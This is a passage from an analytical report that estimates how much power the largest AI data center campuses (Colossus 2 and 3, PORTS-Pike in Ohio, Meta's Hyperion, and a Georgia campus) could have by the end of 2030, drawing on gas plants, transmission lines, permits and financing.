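The projections have erred in both directions. In its first release, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it now has slightly more. In a later forecast, from September, Epoch AI expected the site to stay at 946 MW of IT power until February 2027 and then reach 1,531 MW, but it had passed 1,200 MW by early December.

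Companies that build conventional campuses have tended to finish later than Epoch AI expected, while SpaceXAI has recently been faster. The fastest builder matters more than the average one to a forecast of the largest site, so correcting that forecast for typical delays could make it worse.

### Two extrapolations to the end of 2030

The two calculations below are this report's own. Both start from Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI has not published either as a forecast.

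The first assumes that growth continues at the pace implied by the November ranking. New Carlisle held the record then with 1,037 MW of IT power, and Fairwater is due to have 2,263 MW in May 2028, about 18 months later:

- 2,263 ÷ 1,037 ≈ 2.2, which is a doubling every 16 months
- May 2028 to December 2030 is almost 32 months, or nearly two more doublings
- 2,263 MW × 3.9 ≈ 8.8 GW of IT power

That rounds to 9 GW, or about 10.6 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

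The second counts only sites where construction has begun. The largest of these is Fairwater, so the forecast for 2030 is Fairwater's capacity when complete, about 2.3 GW of IT power and 2.7 GW of facility power.

The 9 GW figure may be too high because it extends a growth rate based on only two points for another two and a half years. The second point is a projection, mostly for buildings that Microsoft had barely started. The figure would also require the record to rise by more than 4 GW of IT power in the last 16 months of the buildup to 2030. Colossus 2, one of the fastest projects so far, added about 1.2 GW in a similar time.

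Money is another obstacle. Epoch AI estimates a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that price, an 8.8 GW campus would cost about $330 billion, compared with $86 billion for Fairwater. Its IT power would also be more than half the combined total of the 96 sites now in the database.

The extrapolation is also very sensitive to its starting point, which matters much more than the second decimal place of the growth rate. Replacing New Carlisle's November record with the 1,246 MW that Colossus 2 had in early December lengthens the doubling time to 20 months and cuts the 2030 forecast to 6.7 GW. The forecast falls because the 2028 figure stays the same, so a higher starting point implies slower growth. But if Colossus 2 reaches 2.5 GW in January 2027 and the record then grows 1.5-fold a year, the forecast is between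 12 and 13 GW.

The 2.3 GW figure has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that nobody will start a larger campus, or expand an existing one beyond the phases Epoch AI counts, in time to add capacity by the end of 2030. That is very unlikely with four years left. Epoch AI's September data had only two milestones after the end of 2028, and the larger was a 528 MW site in Texas. The small number reflects the limited horizon of the data, since companies are not going to stop building in 2029.

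The low figure also leaves out Meta's plans for Hyperion beyond the first phase and the 10 GW campus planned in Ohio. An existing site plus even a small fraction of the Ohio project would exceed 2.3 GW. If Colossus 2 doubles as Musk says, the low figure will be out of date within weeks.

An 8.8 GW campus should be visible long before it opens. Its developer would have to clear the land, pour foundations and install thousands of cooling units, probably over several years. For the campus to be finished by the end of 2030, most of that work would have to be under way by 2029, so by then Epoch AI's method should show whether a campus of that size is being built or has only been announced.

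## The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio: 10 gigawatts planned by 2032

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, near the village of Piketon in southern Ohio, is the most developed plan for a campus of about 10 GW. It has a developer, a tenant, a chip supplier and federal support, but its schedule runs to 2032. Even if construction stays on schedule, the campus will be only about half finished at the end of 2030. As of mid-November 2026, the developer had not started building the data centers.

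### From a uranium plant to OpenAI's lease

The campus will occupy land in and around the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, controls the developer, SB Energy. Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) reports that SB Energy unveiled plans for a 9.2 GW gas plant in February 2026. On 20 March, the US Department of Energy announced a 10 GW data center to go with the gas plant and up to 10 GW of new generating capacity in total, according to Newsday (2026).

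Japan is supposed to pay for the gas plants because its government agreed to finance projects in the United States in return for lower tariffs (Inside Climate News, *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*). The planned $33.3 billion is about $3,600 per kilowatt, roughly four times what Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI assumed for an ordinary gas plant in 2024. The money may cover more than the plants, but the gap is large enough to make those earlier figures look out of date.

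In March, the project had no confirmed tenant. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was negotiating a $250 billion guarantee from Nvidia to help pay for the data center, but the deal they announced on 17 August was smaller. OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power for 20 years, and SB Energy will build, own and run the data centers. Nvidia became the site's only supplier of AI chips, promised credit support for the first 4.25 GW, and agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (NVIDIA, 2026).

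The lease commits OpenAI to less than the 10-gigawatt plan implies. OpenAI will start paying only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus, and it says development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing (OpenAI, 2026).

### What each gigawatt figure measures

News coverage often merges four different capacities:

| Figure | What it measures | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
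| 10 GW | Generating capacity of the new power plants, including 9.2 GW of gas | In phases from 2028 |
| 8 GW | IT power that OpenAI has leased | 2032 |
| 4.25 GW | IT power for which Nvidia offers credit support | 2028 to 2030 |
| 800 MW | First capacity to open | 2028 |

SiliconANGLE describes a "10-gigawatt data center campus", while Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives 8 GW for the computers and 10 GW for the power plants. Both can be right. The March announcement also gave the data center's own size as 10 GW. That is probably the facility power of the same campus, since 8 GW of computers would need 10 GW at a peak PUE of 1.25.

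That leaves little margin in the power supply. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the campus would need 9.6 to 11.2 GW. The upper half of that range may be more realistic because SB Energy plans to use air cooling, which saves water but tends to use more electricity. Ten gigawatts of power plants would include few or no spare units, so the campus would have to draw on the grid when turbines are out of service.

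The most precise figures come from SB Energy's S-1. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that SB Energy has contracts for 17 buildings with 8,024 MW of IT power. Nine of them total 4,248 MW, which matches the capacity Nvidia is supporting, and the other eight total 3,776 MW. The buildings would average 472 MW each, more than all of Colossus 1.

It is less clear whether the first 800 MW is facility power or IT power. Inside Climate News describes it as the data center's electricity demand, which would make it facility power and leave only about 570 to 670 MW for computers. Even if it is IT power, it would fill less than two of the planned buildings.

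### Where the power would come from

OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to rely largely on equipment that the local utility, AEP Ohio, already has. This makes a 2028 opening plausible, because the first building or two would not have to wait for a new power station.

In August 2026, the developer was preparing permit applications for the campus's first gas plant, the PORTS Energy Center, with a capacity of up to about 2 GW. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) reports that construction would begin in the first quarter of 2027 and the first units would start operating in the third quarter of 2028. The October permit records that Salley examined give a lower maximum of 1.77 GW and include a proposal for a 33-mile gas pipeline.

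SB Energy has said it ordered turbines from the manufacturer GE Vernova in time for a 2028 opening. At a public open house in July, it named three models:

- the LM2500, a small turbine similar to a jet engine that can start quickly
- the 6F, which is larger and more efficient
- the 7HA.02, the largest of the three, which would form part of a combined-cycle system

This mix should help with the schedule, because the smaller turbines could begin supplying power while crews finish the combined-cycle units, which take longer to build. But we can't tell from the opening date when the whole plant will be ready.

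After the first plant, about 7.4 GW of the 9.2 GW gas program would remain to be built. These later plants are the most uncertain part of the power supply. According to Latitude Media (2026), SB Energy stated in its S-1 that it does not expect to own or operate any of the program's gas plants. Another SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and the US government will own them. When SB Energy filed the S-1, nobody had signed contracts for the plants, financed them or built them.

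The lack of financing is hard to reconcile with the Japanese money. SB Energy wrote in its application for federal permitting support, *Portsmouth Data Center*, that the Commerce Department had awarded funding for the gas plants under the trade agreement. Most likely, Japan and the United States have allocated the money but not yet completed the loans or investments. Whatever the explanation, investors can't assume the plants are paid for.

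AEP Ohio plans a 765-kilovolt line of about 50 miles between a new substation called Baku, near the campus, and its Gavin substation to the east. Utilities normally build lines of this voltage to move power from large power stations across a region, not to serve a single customer. AEP Ohio expects to build the line between early 2027 and late 2028 if the state approves, according to its *Piketon Area Improvements Project*. It is also planning a second 765-kilovolt line, from Hanging Rock to Baku, so that the grid can keep operating if one line fails. SB Energy will pay for the grid work, at a cost of $4.2 billion according to the March announcement.

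### The case for building power and data centers together

At PORTS-Pike, the partners want to build the power plants, power lines and data centers at the same time, so the campus doesn't have to wait for power from a crowded regional grid. They also hope to avoid a dispute over electricity bills by paying for the lines themselves.

The location helps too, because much of the county's population has worked at the uranium plant or knows someone who did, and many residents want new jobs there. More than 100 people came to the July open house, and Inside Climate News saw no sign of an organized opposition campaign, which is unusual for a large data center. One opponent, a retired healthcare worker who lives about three miles away, said the community had close to zero outspoken critics.

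However, the campus will remain connected to the grid under the plan. The Department of Energy has said the 10 GW of new generation will connect to the local grid, and OpenAI expects every stage after the first to need new transmission. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that a power company affiliated with the project must promise the grid operator that it will ensure the necessary upgrades are completed. The partners don't have to wait for someone else to propose a power plant, but they still need the grid work and the state's approval.

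Building everything at once also means a delay to one part can hold up the others. SB Energy could finish a building on time but earn no rent because the gas plant was six months late. The campus also has no obvious fallback if the later plants fail. Latitude Media thinks PJM, the regional grid operator, is very unlikely to be able to supply the full load because it is already so short of capacity.

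### Permits and county terms in late 2026

The federal review was due to finish in December 2026, but Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) now estimates completion on 29 January 2027 and lists two of the four review processes as complete. SB Energy applied to the US Army Corps of Engineers on 27 May, mainly because construction would affect wetlands and waterways. In June the project entered FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates agencies' reviews and publishes their deadlines but doesn't waive environmental laws. On 28 September, the program's director gave the Corps more time for its environmental assessment and permit decision.

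The scope of the review matters more than a delay of about a month, which is small for a project that runs to 2032. The dashboard describes two data center buildings on 1,300 acres, whereas SB Energy's application for the program described several data center buildings and gas plants on 2,700 acres. Two buildings of average size would have 944 MW of IT power, about an eighth of what OpenAI has leased.

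State reviews have also been slow. In July, local media reported that the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency had found an application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and had asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. By October, the agency had applications for six large data center buildings, and the project had stormwater authorization for construction. Salley cautions that the records don't show final approval for every proposed facility or that full-scale construction is under way.

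The gas plant and the power lines need certificates from another state body, the Ohio Power Siting Board. New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio* reported in the spring that nobody had applied to the board for the gas project, even though SB Energy said construction would start in 2026. By August, the planned start had moved to early 2027.

Pike County is still negotiating its terms with SB Energy. On 18 November, Pike County (2026) published a term sheet for up to 17 buildings and asked residents to comment before the two sides reach a definitive agreement. It proposes that each building pay no property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would make these payments:

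- **Early payments:** $120 million between the signing of the agreement and September 2029, whether or not any building is operating.
- **Annual payments:** about $5.4 million per operating building for 15 years, or $1.38 billion if SB Energy builds all 17.
- **Financing payments:** $100 million each when SB Energy secures construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings, provided a new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax.

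SB Energy would owe the annual payments only for the buildings it completes, so the county has allowed for the possibility that not all 17 will go ahead. Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, had said in July that he and his colleagues were asking how to avoid being left with buildings that nobody could use.

### Who would pay for it

SB Energy has little cash compared with its planned spending. According to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing of 19 November, SB Energy had $997 million of unrestricted cash at the end of September and expected to spend about $173 billion on data centers over roughly six years. That would pay for 8.8 GW of IT power, including two smaller projects, at about $20 billion per gigawatt. The total excludes servers and chips, which the tenants will provide.

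The chips would cost more than the buildings. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* forecasts that the first 4.25 GW will hold about 1.5 million of the company's processors and bring it $150 to $200 billion in revenue. At SB Energy's average cost, the buildings would add about $84 billion. The chips and buildings for roughly half the campus would therefore cost about $230 to $280 billion, excluding the gas plants.

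Nvidia's guarantee should make it easier for SB Energy to borrow. If OpenAI defaulted on its lease by failing to pay rent or becoming insolvent, the owners would first try to find another tenant or sell the assets. If they recovered less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia would make up the difference, up to $105 billion. OpenAI would then have to pay Nvidia back, though it might not be able to repay much if it were insolvent.

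The guarantee does less to protect lenders from construction delays, because it takes effect only as each data center enters service. A building that runs late or never gets power has no paying tenant and no active guarantee. Nvidia also hasn't committed to supporting the remaining 3.75 GW. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor.

In August, SB Energy had not settled how it would finance the campus. A story on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that part of the money might come from SoftBank and from selling SB Energy shares to the public. Investing.com's copy of the story, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, adds that the rest would probably come from project loans and possibly bonds. SB Energy reportedly hoped to raise $5 to $7 billion from the share sale. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting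 Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the sale could slip into 2027. A delay alone would not stop the project, since the sale would cover only a few percent of the total cost, but lenders usually want owners to put in their own money first.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, told Inside Climate News in July that the companies were "basically all bankrolling each other" and that AI revenues would have to grow at a nearly unprecedented rate to justify such spending. Nvidia denies that the financing is circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent, but part of OpenAI's money will come from investors. A fall in investors' confidence in AI could hurt the tenant, the guarantor and the developer at the same time and delay the campus.

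SB Energy also has no experience running a data center. Its application for federal permitting support cited a "proven execution track record" with gigawatt-scale data centers and power generation, but its S-1 states that it has no data center capacity in operation. Its operating assets in June were about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects. The largest data center it has under construction, in Milam County, Texas, will have 753 MW of IT power, less than a tenth of what it plans in Ohio.

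### What could be running at the end of 2030

Neither OpenAI nor SB Energy has published a capacity for the end of 2030, so the estimates below are this report's own. The simplest approach is to draw a straight line between the two dates OpenAI has given, treating the first 800 MW as IT power:

- 8 GW at the end of 2032 − 0.8 GW at the end of 2028 = 7.2 GW in four years
- 7.2 GW ÷ 4 = 1.8 GW a year
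- 0.8 GW + 2 × 1.8 GW = 4.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2030

Nvidia's schedule is almost the same. The company expects its guarantee to take effect between 2028 and 2030, as the first 4.25 GW opens, and *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026) reports the same dates for this phase. This similarity doesn't make the schedule any more realistic, because both figures come from companies involved in the project.

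A second approach counts only the power that would come from existing lines and the first gas plant:

- 0.8 GW + 2 GW = 2.8 GW, using the plant's size in August
- 0.8 GW + 1.77 GW ≈ 2.6 GW, using the maximum in the October records

These figures include power for cooling and other overhead. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 2.6 GW would support about 1.8 to 2.1 GW of IT power, or somewhat less if the gas plant keeps units in reserve. The six buildings in the October records would have room for about 2.8 GW of IT power if they are of average size, so building space would probably not be the limit.

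| Scenario for the end of 2030 | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first 800 MW opens | 0.6 to 0.8 GW | 0.8 to 1.1 GW |
| Existing lines and the first gas plant | about 2 GW | about 2.6 GW |
| First nine buildings open on Nvidia's schedule | 4.25 GW | 5.1 to 5.9 GW |
| Straight line to 8 GW in 2032 | 4.4 GW | 5.3 to 6.2 GW |

The campus will most likely have between about 2 and 4.4 GW of IT power, probably in the lower half of that range. A one-year delay would reduce the straight-line figure to 2.6 GW, and a two-year delay to 0.8 GW. SB Energy would also have to add 1.8 GW of IT power, or almost four buildings, every year for four years, whereas Colossus 2 grew by about 1 GW a year in its first 15 months.

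A shortage of workers could also slow construction. OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years, up from about 10,000 in the March announcement. Not all of those workers would be there at once, but the project would still need thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other specialists in a rural county to build the data centers, on top of about 5,000 skilled workers for the first gas plant.

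To run its first nine buildings by the end of 2030, the campus would need 2.5 to 3.4 GW beyond what the existing lines and the first gas plant can supply. That could come from a second gas plant larger than the first. Since a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, the developer would need permits, financing and turbines by late 2028, only months after the first plant is due to start. If construction took as long as it did at West County in Florida, a plant that got its permit in 2027 would not be finished until 2032.

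The new transmission lines could bring in some of the power instead, if AEP Ohio finishes them roughly on time and PJM finds spare generating capacity elsewhere in the region. The campus could probably exceed 2 GW of IT power this way without a second gas plant, but replacing all of the missing supply from the grid would bring back the problem the plan is meant to avoid.

Reaching the full 8 GW by the end of 2030 would require completing all 17 buildings two years ahead of schedule, which nobody involved is proposing. An early test of whether the site can reach 4.25 GW by then will be whether SB Energy can finance its first few buildings. If the county's terms remain after negotiations, the $100 million payments for the first, third and fifth buildings will publicly show when it has done so.

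## Meta Hyperion and SpaceX Colossus 3

In northeastern Louisiana, a utility is building gas plants for Hyperion, a campus that Meta wants to expand to 5 GW. In southeastern Arizona, SpaceX has asked to build Colossus 3, a campus that would draw up to 6 GW from the grid and have no power plant of its own. Hyperion is years ahead of Colossus 3. Meta has started construction and has a contract with the utility, while SpaceX was still waiting for a county permit in early December 2026.

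### How Hyperion grew from 2 GW to 5 GW

Meta's plans for the site have grown several times:

- **December 2024:** Meta announced a $10 billion campus in Richland Parish with 4 million square feet of buildings. It expected construction to continue through 2030.
- **January 2025:** Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the size as more than 2 GW.
- **July 2025:** Zuckerberg named the campus Hyperion and said it could grow to 5 GW over several years. A Meta spokesperson said it would have 2 GW by 2030.

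Louisiana's economic development agency has since described the 5 GW as IT capacity and put Meta's investment at more than $50 billion.

Only the 2 GW figure came with a year. "Several years" from July 2025 could mean 2030 or 2035, so the 5 GW figure is a goal for the finished campus, not a forecast for 2030. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the 5 GW of IT power would need 6 to 7 GW of facility power.

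The 2 GW figure is more ambiguous because Meta didn't specify whether it meant facility power or IT power. If it meant facility power, Hyperion would have about 1.4 to 1.7 GW for its computers in 2030, close to the 1.6 GW that Epoch AI projects for 2028. If it meant IT power, the campus would need 2.4 to 2.8 GW in total.

### Entergy's gas plants and power lines

Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, owns both power plants and transmission lines, so it can plan the supply for a large customer as one project. A single state regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, decides whether to approve it. Entergy applied in autumn 2024 to build three combined-cycle gas plants of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total. The commission approved them 4–1 in August 2025.

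Two of the plants will be in Richland Parish, and Entergy expects to start them in late 2028. The third, due in late 2029, will be in St. Charles Parish near New Orleans, at the other end of the state. Entergy is also building a 500-kilovolt line and substations to strengthen the grid around the campus.

The third plant can be away from the campus because all three plants will feed Entergy's grid, which will supply the campus. If one plant breaks down, other power stations can make up the difference, so Meta doesn't need to pay for as many spare turbines as an off-grid campus would. Meta can also open its first buildings before the new plants are ready, as long as the existing grid has enough spare power. It may have to, because the first phase of the campus is due in January 2028, almost a year before the first plant.

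In March 2026, Entergy and Meta announced a much larger agreement, under which Entergy would build seven more gas plants with a combined capacity of over 5,200 MW and about 240 miles of new 500-kilovolt lines. The plants still needed the commission's approval at the time.

This agreement closes most of the gap between Meta's stated goal and its power supply. The three original plants could cover only about a third of the 6 to 7 GW that the finished campus would need. All ten could cover it, with some capacity to spare:

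- 2.26 GW + 5.2 GW ≈ 7.5 GW of generating capacity
- 7.5 GW − 6 to 7 GW of facility power = 0.5 to 1.5 GW to spare

The seven plants average about 740 MW each, so the campus could run at full power with one or two of them offline if its peak PUE is near 1.2. At 1.4, it would need power from the rest of the grid as soon as one plant failed.

An agreement to build plants doesn't oblige Meta to fill the campus with computers. Meta's contract for the first three plants runs for 15 years, about half the normal life of a gas plant, so Entergy's other customers could end up paying for plants Meta no longer needs. The commissioners have to weigh that risk again for a group of plants more than twice as large.

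### What Hyperion could run by the end of 2030

Entergy's original schedule allowed about four years between applying for the first three plants and starting two of them, and about five years for the third. Counting from March 2026, the same intervals would end in spring 2030 and spring 2031. Entergy could therefore finish a few of the seven new plants by the end of 2030, but probably not all of them, especially since it would need turbines and crews for several large plants at once.

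The table below shows how much IT power the plants could support at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, assuming the rest of Entergy's grid provides the reserves.

| Gas plants running at the end of 2030 | Generating capacity | IT power they could support |
|---|---|---|
| The three that regulators approved in 2025 | 2.3 GW | 1.6 to 1.9 GW |
| Those three and two of the seven | 3.7 GW | 2.7 to 3.1 GW |
| All ten | 7.5 GW | 5 GW, Meta's stated goal |

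The first row is fairly secure because the plants would still open in time if construction slipped by a year. The second requires more data centers as well as power plants, and Meta would have to start building about a gigawatt of them, beyond the first phase, by around 2028. Hyperion will most likely have around 2 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, and 3 GW is possible if Meta and Entergy both move quickly. Unlike the PORTS-Pike estimate, this one doesn't depend on a developer without data center experience or on loans that nobody has arranged.

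### What SpaceX has requested in Arizona

Colossus 3 would be in Cochise County, about 80 miles east of Tucson, next to a coal and gas power station called the Apache Generating Station. Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied for a county permit on 30 October 2026, and Musk gave the project its name in late November. De Leon (2026), in *Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission*, describes the updated application that SpaceX submitted on 30 November:

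- up to nine single-story computing buildings of about 493,000 square feet each, in four phases
- about 6 GW from the grid when all nine are running
- batteries that can store about 24 gigawatt-hours
- natural gas standby generators of about 10 MW per building, for critical services
- dry cooling, which uses almost no water

The 6 GW is facility power, since it is what the whole campus would draw from the grid. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, it would leave 4.3 to 5 GW for computers. The lower end is more likely, because dry cooling uses the most power on very hot days, which are common in southeastern Arizona. Colossus 3 would then have slightly less IT power than the finished Hyperion, even though its headline figure is higher.

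SpaceX has told the county that it could reduce the campus's consumption when the grid is under strain. The batteries would help, since they could run the whole campus for four hours:

- 24 GWh ÷ 6 GW = 4 hours

That is long enough to get through a summer evening when air conditioners push demand to its peak. A utility may be able to connect such a customer sooner, because it doesn't have to build as much capacity for a few extreme hours. But the batteries don't generate electricity, and the standby generators total only 90 MW, or 1.5% of the load, so the grid has to supply nearly all the electricity.

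SpaceX now plans to use about 1,351 acres for the site, but the permit that county staff recommend would at first cover only the 747 acres in the original application. Under their proposal, staff could add the rest later without another vote by the commission. Most of the additional land is under contract but not yet in SpaceX's possession. All nine buildings would stand on a northern property that includes some of the additional land.

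### Where six gigawatts would come from

*Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) compares the Arizona campus's six-gigawatt load with the record demand of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. The campus would draw nearly two-thirds as much. Kris Mayes, the state's attorney general, says it would need the equivalent of close to 20% of Arizona's current generating capacity (Davis, 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*).

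Two much smaller organizations would deliver this power. The Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (AEPCO) generates electricity and runs high-voltage lines, and the Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative (SSVEC) sells it to local customers. They are still negotiating terms with SpaceX, and the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, must approve the agreement before the campus can get service. SpaceX has no final contract for any of its 6 GW, whereas Meta has had an approved supply for part of Hyperion since 2025.

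The company and the utilities have described the electricity source in several ways. Occhino reports that, according to SpaceX, the Apache station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW. But in a letter to the county on 24 November, SpaceX wrote that it had no direct contract with the station and that it and AEPCO would buy wholesale power from across the western grid. De Leon (2026) reports in *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* that the cooperatives would decide when the system is ready for each phase.

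A utility executive expects SpaceX's data center campus near Willcox to rely largely on solar and wind power and to eventually need new transmission lines, Davis reports in *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*. But in Davis' *Utility CEO*, a utility chief executive said SpaceX won't commit to renewable energy in writing.

It is unclear from these accounts whether anyone would build enough new generation. A solar farm in Arizona produces roughly 30% of its maximum output on average, so supplying 6 GW around the clock from solar alone would take about 20 GW of panels. Four hours of battery storage wouldn't last through the night. Wind farms and gas plants elsewhere could fill the gap, but the cooperatives would then depend on other companies' plants and on transmission lines with spare capacity.

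SpaceX says it will spend $3.6 billion on grid upgrades, about $0.5 billion of it in the first phase. It would pay for them in advance, and the cooperatives would own them. The total works out to about $600 per kilowatt:

- $3.6 billion ÷ 6 million kW = $600 per kW

That amount could plausibly cover lines and substations, but it is far too little for new power plants. At the price Japan is due to pay for the gas plants in Ohio, 6 GW of generating capacity would cost almost $22 billion. Other companies would have to finance those plants and recover the cost through electricity prices.

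The first phase gets 14% of the money, less than the 25% it would get if the four phases were equal. Either the first phase is small or it can use much of the existing grid. It would have about 0.8 GW if spending were proportional to capacity, or 1.3 GW if it had two of the nine buildings.

SpaceX puts the whole investment at more than $50 billion, which appears to exclude the chips. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, the campus would cost $160 to $190 billion with its computers and $50 to $60 billion without them.

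### Why gas turbines worked at Memphis

SpaceX has told the county that it isn't asking to build a gas plant, and its updated application proposes no power plant on the site. However, the Arizona broadcaster KJZZ reported that the campus would use gas turbines until AEPCO could supply the full 6 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) repeats this report but found no confirmation from SpaceX. The application is better evidence of what SpaceX is requesting now, though it doesn't rule out a separate request for turbines if the grid connection is late.

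Turbines would suit a company that needs power quickly. xAI used them to power its Memphis data centers before the grid could, which helped Colossus 2 grow quickly. Small turbines arrive largely assembled, so crews can connect them much faster than they can build a conventional power station, and each batch is useful as soon as a new computing hall opens.

xAI saved some time on permits as well, but this got it into legal trouble. A Reuters investigation found that the company lacked federal air permits for more than 50 turbines in Mississippi, according to Voltgrid News. The newsletter measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, reports that the off-grid strategy led to a lawsuit under the federal Clean Air Act, and that the Justice Department intervened to keep the gas plant running. A developer can't count on the same tolerance in another state with an attorney general who already opposes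 its timetable.

Regulators took longer to approve the permanent plant that is replacing the temporary turbines, granting its permit in March 2026 after more than seven months of review. xAI describes it as a 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, and it was still under construction when xAI published that description.

Six gigawatts would require five such plants. The table below scales up the Southaven plant and one that SpaceX is planning for a data center at Starbase, Texas. Occhino reports that the Texas plant's air permit allows 35 turbines producing 750 MW.

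| Plant | Generating capacity | Turbines | Turbines of the same size for 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, Mississippi | 1.2 GW | 41 | 205 |
| Starbase, Texas | 0.75 GW | 35 | 280 |

Neither total includes spares. At the fuel consumption Aschenbrenner assumed for ordinary generators, 6 GW of generation would burn about 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, which pipelines would have to deliver to a rural site. The Texas permit allows up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so eight plants of that size could emit almost 2,000 tons a year. Regulators would have to consider the combined effect on one valley's air.

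Fewer, larger turbines would use less fuel, but they take longer to build and so lose much of the speed that made the Memphis approach attractive. A bridge of 500 to 1,000 MW for the first phase is much more realistic. SpaceX's plans fit this view, since it chose on-site gas for a site with 750 MW of generating capacity and the grid for the one that needs 6 GW.

### The county vote and the missing dates

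The Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote on the permit on 9 December. It can approve the project (with or without conditions), reject it, or continue the hearing on a later date. Its decision is final unless someone appeals to the county's Board of Supervisors.

On 19 November, Mayes asked the commission to delay its vote until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews, a request her office announced in *Attorney General Mayes Urges Cochise County to Delay Vote*. SpaceX replied that a delay would only postpone the other approvals, because agencies issue them after the county decides whether to allow the campus. The supervisors agreed with SpaceX. They wrote to Mayes on 1 December that a permit would be only the beginning of the process, as De Leon reported in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (2026). Their chairman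 expected the remaining steps to take months.

County staff recommend approval with 13 conditions. Under one of them, SSVEC and AEPCO would have to confirm in writing before each phase how much power is available, and SpaceX couldn't connect the phase until they did. Approval would therefore allow SpaceX to build as many as nine buildings, but it wouldn't show that there is enough power for more than the first few.

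SpaceX plans to start building the first of four phases in April 2027. Published accounts of its application give no other dates for any phase, including opening dates. KJZZ mentioned a construction timeline from SpaceX, but Voltgrid News found no dates for it.

If Colossus 3 took as long as the campuses in Epoch AI's first release, it would reach 1 GW of facility power between spring 2028 and late 2030. To have all 6 GW by the end of 2030, SpaceX would have to add capacity at this rate:

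- 6 GW ÷ 3.75 years = 1.6 GW a year

Colossus 2 has grown by about 1.4 GW of facility power a year, so SpaceX might be able to construct the buildings fast enough. The power supply is the greater obstacle. New transmission lines in the United States have taken about ten years, and the cooperatives would need most of the new lines and power plants in less than four years.

A reasonable estimate for Colossus 3 at the end of 2030 is 1 to 2 GW of facility power, or roughly 0.7 to 1.7 GW of IT power. A second phase could take the campus to about 3 GW if the western grid has more spare power than the attorney general fears, or if SpaceX brings in turbines. But the campus could also have nothing running by then, because SpaceX doesn't yet have a permit, a final power contract or all of the land.

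### OpenAI's 3.2 GW campus in Georgia

OpenAI is planning a smaller campus in Georgia. In *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center*, Collins (2026) reported in July that the company was offering commitments to local residents in the hope of avoiding the opposition other data centers have met. At 3.2 GW, the campus would be about half the size of Colossus 3. If that figure covers the whole site, the campus would have almost twice the facility power Colossus 2 has today, with 2.3 to 2.7 GW for its computers.

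The price is about $9 billion per gigawatt, close to the $8 billion implied by SpaceX's figures for Arizona, so it probably leaves out the chips too. Estimating the campus's 2030 capacity would also require knowing whether its electricity will come from the grid or from on-site plants, and when each phase will open. If most of the 3.2 GW came online by the end of 2030, the Georgia campus could rival Hyperion without anyone building a 5 GW site.

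## Turbines, transmission lines, permits and local consent

No operating site has 2 GW of IT power yet. To exceed that by the end of 2030, a campus needs a source of electricity, equipment to deliver it, permission to build, thousands of workers and more than $75 billion. The table below shows the latest date a developer could start on each item and still finish by December 2030, given typical lead times.

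| What the campus needs | Typical lead time | Latest start | Harder for one large site than for several small ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines, newly ordered | Four to five years at GE Vernova | Already past | Hardly |
| Transformers and switchgear | Two to three years | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | A little |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 55 months | May 2026 | Yes |
| Long transmission line | About ten years | End of 2020 | Yes |
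| Short transmission line, with quick approval | About three years | End of 2027 | Yes |
| Short gas pipeline | About two years | End of 2028 | Yes |
| Construction of the buildings | Two to three years | 2028 | Yes, because of labor |
| Financing for the buildings | Needed before construction | 2028 | Yes, for a single owner |

Three of these dates have passed, so a developer starting now is unlikely to build a very large campus by 2030. Such a campus is still possible because several developers started in time or can use a substitute.

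### Gas turbines

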